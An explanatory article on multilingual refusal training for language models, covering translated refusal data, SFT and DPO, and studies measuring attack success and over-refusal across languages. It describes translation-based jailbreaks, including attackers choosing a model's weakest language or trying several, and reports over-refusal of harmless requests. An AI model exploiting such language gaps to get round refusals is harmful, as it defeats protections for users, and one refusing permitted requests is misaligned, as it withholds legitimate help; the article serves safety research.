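# Which languages to translate refusal data into, and how far refusals carry over to other languages

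## Refusal training, translated attacks and the choice of languages

In refusal training, developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually mixed with harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Most of these examples are in English, but people use the models in a hundred languages or more, and a request that a model refuses in English can draw a harmful answer when translated. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety training in English does not transfer reliably to other languages. One of the causes they list is that models learn from far more text in some languages than in others.

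Translating the English examples is the obvious fix. This is fairly routine for a few large languages but not for a hundred, because translation systems are poor in some of them and qualified reviewers are scarce in others. So a developer has to pick some languages and hope that refusals learned in those carry over to the rest.

### How an attack becomes a training example

Suppose a tester finds a harmful fraud request in English by red teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. The tester can be a person or another model. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists automated methods that mix languages within a request or spread an attack over several turns. After recording the request, the developer wants the model to refuse it in Urdu as well.

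Language models that refuse harmful requests often refuse to translate them too. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) avoids this by sorting the data with a safety classifier (a separate model that labels text safe or unsafe) and sending everything unsafe to Google's conventional translation service, which does not refuse. Unsafe samples made up only about 5% of that dataset. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) replaced the few words that make a request harmful with labelled blanks, had a model translate the harmless text that remained, and filled the blanks directly in the target language. One English request could yield up to 15 harmful versions per language this way. Filling the same blanks with harmless words produced harmless requests with nearly the same wording, which are useful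 for teaching a model to refuse only the harmful ones.

Next, the Urdu request needs a matching refusal. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) had a model write English refusals for unsafe requests and helpful answers for safe ones, then machine-translated the requests and responses into ten African languages. Annotators corrected the translations and checked that each refusal still declined the request and that translation had not made an unsafe request safe.

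That second check matters because a bad translation can turn the fraud request into an ordinary question about banking, and a model that learns to refuse such questions becomes less useful without becoming safer. *CultureGuard* (2025) uses an inexpensive automatic filter that translates the text back into English and compares its safety label with the original's. The filter is appealing because no part of it has to work in Urdu, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the Urdu reads like something an Urdu speaker would write.

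Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, generated requests directly in 12 European languages and filtered more strictly. They kept a request only if two safety classifiers labelled it unsafe and a language detector confirmed its language. They then collected one refusal and one harmful answer for each request, and kept the pair if both classifiers labelled the refusal safe and at least one labelled the harmful answer unsafe. This left over 4,000 pairs per language.

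### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

The finished example enters training in one of two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the given answer. If *x* is the request and *y* the refusal, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

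Here π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to the answer *y* given the request *x*, and 𝔼 is the average over all examples. A refusal with a probability of 1% contributes a loss of 4.6, and one with a probability of 50% contributes 0.7, so training has the strongest effect where a refusal is still unlikely. The same formula applies to the harmless requests in the mix, with a helpful answer as *y*.

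Direct preference optimization, or DPO, needs two answers to each request: a preferred one, *y_w* (here the refusal), and a dispreferred one, *y_l* (the harmful answer). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human preferences. The method starts from a ratio, ρ(*y*) = π_θ(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*), where the reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The ratio measures how far an answer's probability has moved from that starting point. The loss is

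$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\Big)\Big]$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. At the start of training, ρ is 1 for both answers and the loss is 0.693. If the refusal then becomes twice as likely and the harmful answer half as likely, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss depends on how ρ for the refusal compares with ρ for the harmful answer, so DPO also trains the model directly against the harmful answer, which supervised fine-tuning on refusals never includes.

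Developers often use both. Neuwinger and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning first and then DPO on answers sampled from the fine-tuned model.

### Attack success and over-refusal

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, so a lower rate is safer. If testers send a model 200 harmful requests in Urdu and it gives harmful answers to 30, the rate is 15%. Over-refusal is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. If it refuses 16 of 200 harmless requests, the rate is 8%. The two rates should be read together, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%.

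Attack success and over-refusal can move in opposite directions, sometimes sharply. When Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, its attack success rate on a test in 60 languages fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, while over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. DPO then lowered over-refusal to 19.8% and attack success to 2.9%. Some of the over-refusal may be an artefact, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked test requests as harmless.

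Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Krasnodębska and colleagues count harmful answers. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a benchmark of translated and otherwise altered attacks in 18 languages, counts every coherent reply that a judge model (a model used to classify answers) does not label a refusal. If the model in the earlier example gave 30 harmful answers to the 200 Urdu requests and another 20 coherent replies that missed the point, the attack success rate would be 15% by the first count and 25% by the second. Such replies are common in languages that a model handles badly. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with unsafe requests simply because their answers were linguistically inadequate. In a table of results, this can be mistaken for safety, and it may disappear as the model gets better at the language.

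Some studies also measure reply-language consistency, the share of replies written in the language of the request. An Urdu speaker who gets a stock refusal in English is protected but may not know why the model declined.

### Family, script and resource level

Linguists group languages into families by common descent, and families into branches of closer relatives. Hindi, Urdu and Sindhi belong to the Indo-Aryan branch of the Indo-European family, while Kannada, a major language of southern India, belongs to the unrelated Dravidian family. A language's script, or writing system, need not follow its descent. Hindi and Urdu speakers can understand one another in everyday speech, but Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in the Arabic script. Sindhi is written mainly in an extended Perso-Arabic script, and in India also in Devanagari, according to *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer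 for Sindhi* (Nawaz, Fareed and Sadaf, 2026).

A language's resource level is the amount of text available for training models, and the term is loosely defined. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a machine translation project covering 204 languages, calls a language low-resource if fewer than a million public sentence pairs link it to any other language in the set. By that rule, 150 languages are low-resource.

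| Language | Family and branch | Main script | Resource level in *No Language Left Behind* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Indo-European, Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | High |
| Urdu | Indo-European, Indo-Aryan | Arabic | Low |
| Sindhi | Indo-European, Indo-Aryan | Arabic | Low |
| Kannada | Dravidian, South Dravidian | Kannada | Low |

Hindi and Urdu share a branch but differ in the other two columns, while Urdu and Kannada share only the low-resource label. A developer who knows one of these properties of a language can infer little about the others.

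The term "low-resource" has no settled meaning. Ifebi and colleagues place Hindi in the third of their four tiers, "mid-low", and *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asia, treats even Hindi as low-resource compared with English, because a language with many speakers can still have little good digital text. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) found that papers define the term by different criteria, and that those which define it by a lack of data disagree about which kind of data. In the experiments of Krasnodębska and colleagues, the low-resource group consists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The lowest tier of Ifebi and colleagues contains Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese, so a refusal result for one group is weak evidence about the other.

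Script affects a model mainly through the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the units the model processes, called tokens. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) explains the usual method, byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text. Common English words end up as single tokens, but words in a script that is rare in the sample get few merges and remain in fragments. At worst they remain as raw bytes, three for every character in the scripts of India.

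With the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3, Shravan counted 1.24 tokens per word in English, 1.39 in Hindi and 3.26 in Kannada. Nawaz and colleagues measured 2.31 for Sindhi, on different texts. Kannada often uses one word where Hindi uses several, so these ratios overstate how many more tokens a whole Kannada sentence needs. Being related to Hindi doesn't keep the count low. Odia, which is also Indo-Aryan but has its own script, needs 4.83 tokens per word. Because Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in Arabic script, a Hindi sentence and its Urdu equivalent share almost no meaningful tokens, however alike they sound.

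### The decision, and what transfer would have to show

Suppose a developer's data and budget allow for 12,000 translated examples. The developer could train on 100 examples in each of 120 languages, or on 1,000 in each of 12 languages and none in the other 108. For comparison, Krasnodębska and colleagues trained on 2,889 pairs in each of their languages. Even when translation is free, adding more examples can make a model worse at other tasks. The fine-tuning that made Olmo-3-7B safer also lowered its score on a school mathematics test from 83.0% to 75.6%.

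Translation and checking both cost money, and the costs vary. *CREST* (2025), a project to train safety classifiers for many languages, used open translation models where they worked well and paid for commercial language models for many of the other languages. Human work is slower. For *No Language Left Behind*, professional translators and reviewers took an average of 119 days to finish about 3,000 sentences in one language, and 287 days in the slowest case. Those were neutral sentences from Wikimedia sites. With harmful requests, it is also necessary to find people willing to read them. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), Wang and colleagues used machine translation followed by two rounds of professional proofreading for XSafety, a test set of 2,800 requests in ten languages. In *AfriGuard*, three native speakers judged whether each of roughly 2,000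 requests per language was safe, making about 6,000 judgements per language, not counting any review of the translations.

The problem is to decide which languages should receive refusal data, and how much each, to protect users of all hundred-odd languages as well as possible without increasing over-refusal. The answer depends on transfer, the change in refusals in one language caused by refusal training in another. If transfer were perfect, English data would be enough for every language, but if there were none, every language left out of the training would stay as exposed as before.

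Measuring how far refusals carry over requires a training language, which receives refusal data, and a held-out language, which receives none and is used only for testing. Suppose a model's attack success rate in Urdu drops from 40% to 25% after training on Hindi refusals. The same number of extra English examples might have produced the same drop, so a fair test requires training a second copy of the model on those English examples. It also requires measuring over-refusal in Urdu, because the model may just have become more likely to refuse any request.

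Training on Hindi and evaluating on Urdu tests whether refusals carry over between related languages with different scripts. Training on Arabic, a Semitic language, and evaluating on Urdu tests whether a shared script is enough without common descent. Hindi to Kannada is the hard case because the two languages share neither descent nor script, and Kannada, the held-out language, has little text of its own. Urdu to Sindhi would probably give the most encouraging result, but it would explain the least because the two share both a branch and a script. Arabic to Urdu doesn't fully isolate the effect of script, since a model could also rely on shared loanwords. Nawaz and colleagues added Urdu, Persian and Arabic text when building their Sindhi tokenizer, for its loanwords as well as its letters.

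## Which languages have the weakest refusals

In 2023, refusals seemed weakest in languages with little available text. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) machine-translated 520 harmful English requests into twelve languages and sent them to GPT-4. The attack success rate was under 1% in English and 53% in Zulu. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages, and also found that harmful answers were more likely in languages with little text.

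Newer models fit that pattern less well. Neuwinger and colleagues ran MultiJail on recent open models, and a small Qwen3.5 model roughly fit it, with no harmful answers in the three high-resource languages and 2.2% in the three low-resource ones. But Olmo 3 7B gave slightly more harmful answers in the high-resource languages (6.8%) than in the low-resource ones (6.0%), and the most in the three medium-resource languages (8.9%).

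### English against translation in current models

In October 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues published a much larger comparison of existing models, separate from their training experiments. They used their method of blanks and fillings to turn 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English test set, into about 174,000 versions in 60 languages. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to the original English requests and to the translated versions, and how often it refused harmless requests built from the same sentences.

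| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, translated | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 31.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 33.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 20.9% | 10.2% |
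| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 15.2% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo 3.1 32B gave no harmful answers to the 200 English requests but answered about one in seven harmfully in translation, a problem that testing only in English would have missed. Qwen3.5 27B, a model of similar size, stayed near zero in both English and translation and refused few harmless requests, so the gap is avoidable. Increasing size alone doesn't close it, since the 70B version of Apertus, a Swiss model, did worse in translation than the 8B version.

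Unlike the other models, Llama 3.3 70B did worse on English requests than on translated ones. The English figure comes from only 200 requests, but its 95% confidence interval (8.5% to 18.0%) is still well above the interval for translations (4.5% to 6.1%). When the researchers rewrote the English requests in the same way as the translated ones, the gap narrowed to 8.0% for English against 5.3% for translations.

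Llama 3.3 70B had its lowest attack success rate in Dutch, at 0.4%, but it also seems to be more likely to refuse almost anything in Dutch. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the model recognises harm better in other languages. It refused 27.8% of harmless requests in Dutch, compared with 0.7% in English. On a second test, built from 500 different requests in 44 languages, it refused half of the harmless requests in Dutch and 1.3% in English. Olmo 3.1 32B does the opposite, refusing fewer requests of every kind in languages other than English.

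The second test also reversed the result for Gemma 4 31B. The model had done slightly worse in English on the first test, but on the second it gave harmful answers to 0.8% of the original English requests and 3.2% of the translated ones. Small differences between English and translation therefore probably depend as much on the choice of requests as on the model.

Differences between models are larger than most differences between languages. In Bengali, attack success ran from 0.2% for Qwen3.5 27B to 25.1% for Olmo 3.1 32B. Qwen's worst language was Zulu, at 1.2%, which was still safer than Olmo's best language after English, French, at 2.4%. The order of the languages also changes between models, so a list of weak languages drawn up on one model can be wrong for another. Hungarian was the weakest language for Apertus 70B, at 24.0%, but Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers to only 1.2% of the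 Hungarian requests.

A model with a low average can also have weak refusals in a few languages. Apertus v1.5 8B averaged 1.9% in translation, but it reached 15.5% in Yoruba, 11.1% in Hausa and 9.0% in Zulu. The old rule that refusals are weakest in languages with little text still works quite well for this model.

All eight models have downloadable weights, and their results may not hold for proprietary chatbots. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested one proprietary chatbot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reported refusal rates of about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. This is weak evidence because the study used only 14 requests per language, and the English requests were blunt while the others used a role, a story or a historical pretext. Faruna also detected refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot", so a refusal written in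 Yoruba could count as compliance.

### What predicts a weak language

The most direct test of resource level comes from Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*. They sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to five leading models of that year in each of the 24 official languages of the European Union. As a measure of resource level they took each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and fitted this equation to the answers:

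$$P(\text{model accepts a harmful request}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 X)}}$$

Here *X* is the logarithm of the language's share, and a negative β₁ means the model accepts more harmful requests in languages with less text. The estimate was −0.15 for GPT-4o and −0.19 for Mistral Large 2. If the logarithm is natural, the odds of a harmful answer in a language with a tenth of the text are about 41% higher for GPT-4o and 55% higher for Mistral Large 2. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, Kanepajs and colleagues could not distinguish the effect from zero. Refusals of harmless requests had no detectable relation to resource level in any of the five models.

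Resource level had a moderate effect on two of the five models. The EU's languages cover a narrow range of resource levels, with no Zulu or Hausa, and a wider range might have produced a stronger effect. The calculation also treats each model's 2,400 answers as independent, although they come from only 24 languages, so the two positive results probably look more certain than they are.

Even across a wider range of languages, refusals aren't always weakest in the languages with the least text. Neuwinger and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B before they trained it further. It gave harmful answers to 30.7% of requests in Korean, which has a great deal of text, and 30.8% in Bengali. The rate was 8.7% in Hausa and 4.6% in Irish, the lowest of all 59 translated languages and below the 9.9% in English. If a developer had prioritized the languages with the least text for this model, they would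 have started with some of the safest ones and left out Korean.

Language family is the other candidate, and the main evidence on it is Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety*. The company sells multilingual training data and safety evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps between languages. It translated English requests into 78 other languages, sent them to ten unnamed models, and scored more than 210,000 answers automatically. The share of unsafe answers was as much as 25 percentage points higher in the other languages than in English, though for some models the gap was under 6 points because they were already unsafe in English. According to MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*, the share of unsafe answers about hate and discrimination was below 10% in English but between 40% and 50% in several other languages.

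Welo Data found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo languages (such as Yoruba and Zulu) and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the rate of unsafe answers in the Indo-European languages were 20%, these odds would mean a rate of roughly 29% to 32% in the other two families. Word order, such as whether the verb comes before the object, made no meaningful difference.

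Welo Data attributes the pattern across language families to differences in the amount of data. This is plausible, but its study is poorly suited to showing it, because it classes all 78 languages as low-resource and so can't compare a language like Zulu with one like Korean. For the same reason, the study doesn't really conflict with the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Welo Data assumed that the weakest refusals would be in low-resource languages and asked only which of those were worst.

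In Llama 3.1 8B, attack success seems to depend on a language's branch within its family. The rate was almost identical in the three East Slavic languages, at 9.2% in Russian, 9.4% in Belarusian and 9.9% in Ukrainian, although Belarusian has far less text than Russian. It was at least twice as high in the six South Slavic languages, from 20.1% in Bosnian to 26.1% in Macedonian. Refusals may carry over between close relatives, but the model may also simply read and write close relatives about equally well. The pattern does not hold in Olmo 3 7B, where the rate was 12.7% in Belarusian, 16.0% in Russian and 34.1% in Ukrainian.

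### Refusal or failure to understand

Llama 3.1 8B seems better at refusing in Irish than in English, either because it really is or because its Irish answers are useless. Over-refusal helps to tell which, because a model that has learned to refuse in a language will usually refuse some harmless requests in it too.

| Language | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
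| Irish | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Vietnamese | 5.8% | 14.5% |
| Hausa | 8.7% | 10.4% |
| English | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Korean | 30.7% | 1.0% |
| Bengali | 30.8% | 0.3% |

In Vietnamese and Hausa, attack success is low but the model also refuses many harmless requests, so it does refuse in these languages, though perhaps without distinguishing well between harmful and harmless requests. In Korean and Bengali, it refuses very few harmless requests and answers many harmful ones, as we would expect if its refusals were weak. In Irish, it gives few harmful answers and refuses 0.0% of harmless requests. Either it separates harmful from harmless Irish requests almost perfectly, or it often fails to produce a usable answer. The second seems much more likely for an 8B model, although the 0.0% may rest on few answers, since for at least one language Neuwinger and colleagues could score fewer than 30 replies to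 harmless requests.

Yong and colleagues' older results show the same problem because they counted unclear answers separately. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 29% of requests in Hmong, compared with 53% in Zulu, but it refused only 5% of the Hmong requests. The other 67% of its Hmong replies were unclear, and often it just named the language or translated the request into English. Of the clear Hmong replies, 86% were harmful. Yong and colleagues note that they did not establish how much of this came from bad translation of the requests and how much from GPT-4's poor command of Hmong.

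How researchers treat useless replies can greatly change a result. Neuwinger and colleagues ran Apertus 8B through the translated HarmBench requests twice. In the first run, they scored every reply. Before the second, they added a filter that removes degenerate replies, such as endless repetition or an echo of the request. Attack success rose from 4.9% to 31.8% in Amharic and from 9.6% to 26.7% in Yoruba, but barely changed in French, from 4.9% to 4.8%. The filter is probably the main reason for the increases, because degenerate replies counted as safe in the first run.

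Both Amharic figures are valid, but they measure different things. The lower one is closer to what an Amharic speaker would encounter today. The higher one matters more for planning refusal data, because the next version of the model may be better at Amharic. The higher figure is also less certain, because the replies that pass the filter are not a random sample.

### Ordinary users and attackers

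How much a weak language matters depends on who uses it. Suppose that *u* is a language's share of all the harmful requests that ordinary users send, and *a* is the attack success rate in that language. The share of those requests that get a harmful answer is then the sum over all languages:

$$\text{exposure of ordinary users} = \sum_{\ell} u_\ell \, a_\ell$$

Cutting the rate by 5 points in a language that accounts for 20% of requests lowers the overall rate by 1 point. Cutting it from 30% to zero in a language that accounts for 1% of requests lowers the overall rate by only 0.3 points.

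A developer can estimate each language's share of harmful requests from its own logs. Outsiders can use the number of speakers as a rough substitute. In the EU, according to Kanepajs and colleagues, English is the first mother tongue of 9.2 million people, and other high-resource languages are the mother tongue of 326.9 million. Medium-resource languages, which each make up between 0.1% and 1% of Common Crawl, have 83.3 million native speakers, and low-resource languages have 2.2 million. If everyone sent the same number of harmful requests in their mother tongue, lowering attack success by 1 percentage point in the medium-resource languages would prevent as many harmful answers as lowering it by 38 points in the low-resource ones.

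People don't use chatbots so evenly. Many speakers of small European languages can write to a chatbot in English, and some probably do so because the answers are better. This would make the low-resource share even smaller, at least until the models improve. The balance is different outside Europe. Yong and colleagues put the number of people who speak low-resource languages at about 1.2 billion. The two languages in which Llama 3.1 8B's refusals are weak are also widely spoken, since Korean has tens of millions of speakers and Bengali has hundreds of millions.

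Ordinary users also don't write translated English, so Neuwinger and colleagues made a second set of requests that name local groups, events and institutions. Most of the leading models gave fewer harmful answers to these than to plain translations, but there were large exceptions. In Hausa, attack success rose from 11.1% to 38.6% for Apertus v1.5 8B and from 11.0% to 19.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. For some communities, a translated test may seriously understate how often a model gives harmful answers.

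A deliberate attacker doesn't have to write in the language they speak. With machine translation they can choose whichever language works best, so the number of speakers is irrelevant and the average over languages tells a developer very little. The attacker's success rate is at least that of the weakest language:

$$\text{exposure to an attacker} \;\ge\; \max_{\ell} \, a_\ell$$

An attacker who can try several languages usually succeeds more often than one who uses a single language. Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 in four low-resource languages and counted a request as successful if it worked in at least one of them. The success rate was 79%, against 53% for Zulu alone. It would have been 84% if success in each language had been independent of success in the others, so each further language helped the attacker nearly as much as an independent attempt would have.

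Even very safe models look worse when results are counted by original request. Qwen3.5 27B gave harmful answers to 0.4% of translated requests, but 42% of the original requests it refused in English got a harmful answer in at least one version. For Olmo 3.1 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was 100%. Each request had around 870 versions, which differed in wording and detail as well as language, so translation explains only part of these results.

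Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4's harmful answers in low-resource languages were less detailed than those it gave to a well-known English jailbreak. An attacker needs a useful answer, so a language the model writes badly is less attractive, whatever its refusal rate. A language like Korean is more worrying because a model is likely to write it well.

If the developer of Llama 3.1 8B halved the attack success rate in Korean and changed nothing else, Korean speakers would see a large improvement, but an attacker could switch to Bengali (30.8%) or Nepali (30.9%) and succeed as often as before. To protect ordinary users, the developer can rank languages by use multiplied by weakness and start at the top. To stop attackers, it has to lower the rate in every language in which the model can write a useful answer, including those few people use with a chatbot.

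## What refusal training in English alone protects

A developer who trains only on English refusals pays nothing for translation and doesn't need reviewers who read Bengali or Hausa. English-only training is therefore the baseline, and translating an example is worthwhile only if it makes the model safer than another English example would. The evidence on how much English data helps other languages is mixed, and one of the most encouraging results comes from a task other than refusal.

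### Toxic text in 17 languages

English training worked surprisingly well against toxic text, such as insults and threats. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) applied DPO to six models, using 24,576 English prompts, each paired with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages that were likely to draw toxic text, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues think the larger models improved less because training adjusted under 2% of their parameters, compared with all of mGPT's.

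Some languages benefited much more than others. In mGPT, toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish and Dutch, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues could partly predict this from how similarly the model represents a sentence and its English translation. At each layer, a model turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, *h*. For 200 toxic prompts in a language *X*, they checked how often the English sentence with the most similar numbers was the correct translation, and averaged the result over the model's *L* layers:

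$$\text{retrieval accuracy}(X) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,i = \arg\max_{j}\ \text{sim}\big(h^{\ell}_{X,i},\,h^{\ell}_{\text{en},j}\big)\Big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the closest English sentence *j* is the translation of sentence *i*, and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would score 0.5%. Across languages, this accuracy correlated with the percentage fall in toxicity at 0.73, so it accounts for roughly half of the variation between languages.

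Such a predictor could be useful to developers, because it needs only a few hundred translated sentences and no training. It is less clear what it measures, because Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech also had the least text in mGPT's training data, and the languages that did best are close relatives of English written in the same script. Li and colleagues tested the predictor only on toxicity, so it may not work for refusals.

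Avoiding toxic text probably carries over to other languages more easily than refusing harmful requests. Toxicity is largely a matter of wording, so a model can avoid it by making insults and obscenities less likely. A polite guide to insurance fraud would pass the toxicity test. To refuse to write that guide, a model has to identify what the request is for and then give one particular kind of reply. Li and colleagues drew the same contrast, because earlier studies had found that refusals of malicious requests carried over poorly.

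### Four mixtures of European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested refusals directly using their dataset RefusEU, which has 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test requests in each of 12 European languages. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from which other developers had removed the refusals, and used DPO to train a separate copy of each model on each of four data mixtures. The table shows the average attack success rate over all 12 languages and over the six they class as low-resource, which are all Slavic or Baltic.

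| Training data | Examples | 8B, all 12 | 8B, low-resource | 70B, all 12 | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.38% | 58.99% | 67.93% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52% | 3.29% | 5.12% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20% | 3.85% | 2.89% | 5.18% |
| All but English | 31,779 | 2.13% | 2.89% | 2.01% | 2.86% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 3.52% | 5.98% | 0.47% | 0.77% |

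Refusal training in English alone lowered attack success by 56.9 percentage points in the 8B model, 99% of the reduction from the best mixture. In the 70B model it lowered attack success by 62.8 points, 93% of the best result.

After refusal training in English alone, the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 5.12% of the 16,800 test requests, or about 860, compared with about 79 after training on all twelve languages. Most of the 860 were in a few languages. Attack success was 0.05% in English but 13.54% in Slovak and 19.80% in Slovenian. Training on all twelve languages reduced it to 0.71% in Slovak and 1.47% in Slovenian.

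The mixtures ranked differently at the two model sizes. The balanced mixture of all twelve languages gave the best result for the 70B model and the worst for the 8B model. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that this mixture was the safest at both sizes, but their averages for the 8B model contradict this. English-only training was the worst choice for the 70B model but the second best for the 8B model.

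On two other tests of the 8B model, training on English alone also did at least as well as training on all twelve languages. On RTP-LX, the set of toxic prompts that Li and colleagues had used, attack success fell from 18.12% to 0.99% after English-only training and to 2.23% after training on all twelve. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, a similar test in eight of the languages, it fell from 19.34% to 3.03% after English-only training and to 3.04% after training on all twelve.

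### Why the model sizes might disagree

Nobody has yet explained the reversal. The 8B model's low rates may partly reflect poor answers. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave each model 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence, and had a judge model score the answers for correctness from 1 to 5. In the six low-resource languages, the 8B model averaged 2.05 before training and 1.14 after English-only training. A model that can barely rephrase a sentence in Latvian is unlikely to write a usable guide to fraud in that language. After English-only training, only 69% of the 8B model's replies to the harmful test requests were in the language of the request.

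The 70B model scored 3.48 on the same tasks after English-only training and kept replying in the right language. It could still write a harmful answer in Slovenian if it failed to refuse, so its results are probably the better guide to whether English refusals carry over. They are also more relevant to current models, which tend to be more capable than Llama 3.1 8B.

Training length could also matter. Krasnodębska and colleagues used twice as many machines for the 70B model as for the 8B model, with the same settings on each. If they split the examples among the machines in the usual way, the 70B model received half as many updates from the same data. That was enough for English, but it may have been too few for the refusals to carry over to Slovenian. Training longer on the same English examples would be an easy way to test this.

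Some of the differences may be due to chance, since Krasnodębska and colleagues report only one result for each mixture and no margins of error. For the 70B model, attack success in Polish rose from 0.55% to 8.25% when English was left out, although both mixtures contained the same Polish data. Polish alone accounts for about two fifths of the difference in average attack success between the two mixtures. Leaving out English probably should not have such a large effect on a language that was still in the training data.

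According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model family, Llama 3 supports eight languages and Meta did no safety training for use in others. The eight include all six of RefusEU's high-resource languages and none of its low-resource ones. With the refusals removed, attack success was about the same in both groups, but refusal training in English alone then lowered it to 1.17% in the high-resource group and 9.06% in the low-resource group for the 70B model. The high-resource languages may have done better because they have more text, or because some of Meta's safety training remained and English data was enough to restore it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

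### More languages or more data

The twelve-language mixture contains twelve times as many examples as the English-only one. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained on every mixture three times, so the larger mixtures also meant proportionally more training. The 70B model may have done better with twelve languages because of the languages, the number of examples or both.

Suppose *A*(*k*, *n*) is the attack success rate after training on *n* examples spread over *k* languages. The measured difference then splits into two parts:

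$$A(12,\,34668) - A(1,\,2889) = \underbrace{A(12,\,34668) - A(1,\,34668)}_{\text{effect of more languages}} + \underbrace{A(1,\,34668) - A(1,\,2889)}_{\text{effect of more data}}$$

The left side is −4.65 points for the 70B model and +1.00 for the 8B model. Dividing it between the two effects requires a model trained on 34,668 English examples, which Krasnodębska and colleagues did not include. English examples are the cheapest to produce, so if they had the same effect as examples in twelve languages, translation would waste money.

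Comparing 2,889 English examples with 2,889 spread over twelve languages, about 240 in each, would also help, because that comparison is closer to the choice a developer with a fixed budget faces. The four mixtures can't show whether 240 Slovenian examples would protect Slovenian speakers better than 2,889 English ones.

Two comparisons are less affected by the problem. The first is between training on all twelve languages and training on all but English, where the data differ by only 8% in volume. Leaving out English made the 8B model safer (2.13% against 3.52%) and the 70B model less safe (2.01% against 0.47%), although the odd Polish result makes the 70B figure hard to trust. In the second, Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model on each language in a separate run, and English gave the lowest average of the twelve. English therefore looks like a sensible choice for a developer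 who can train in only one language, at least for European languages and a small model.

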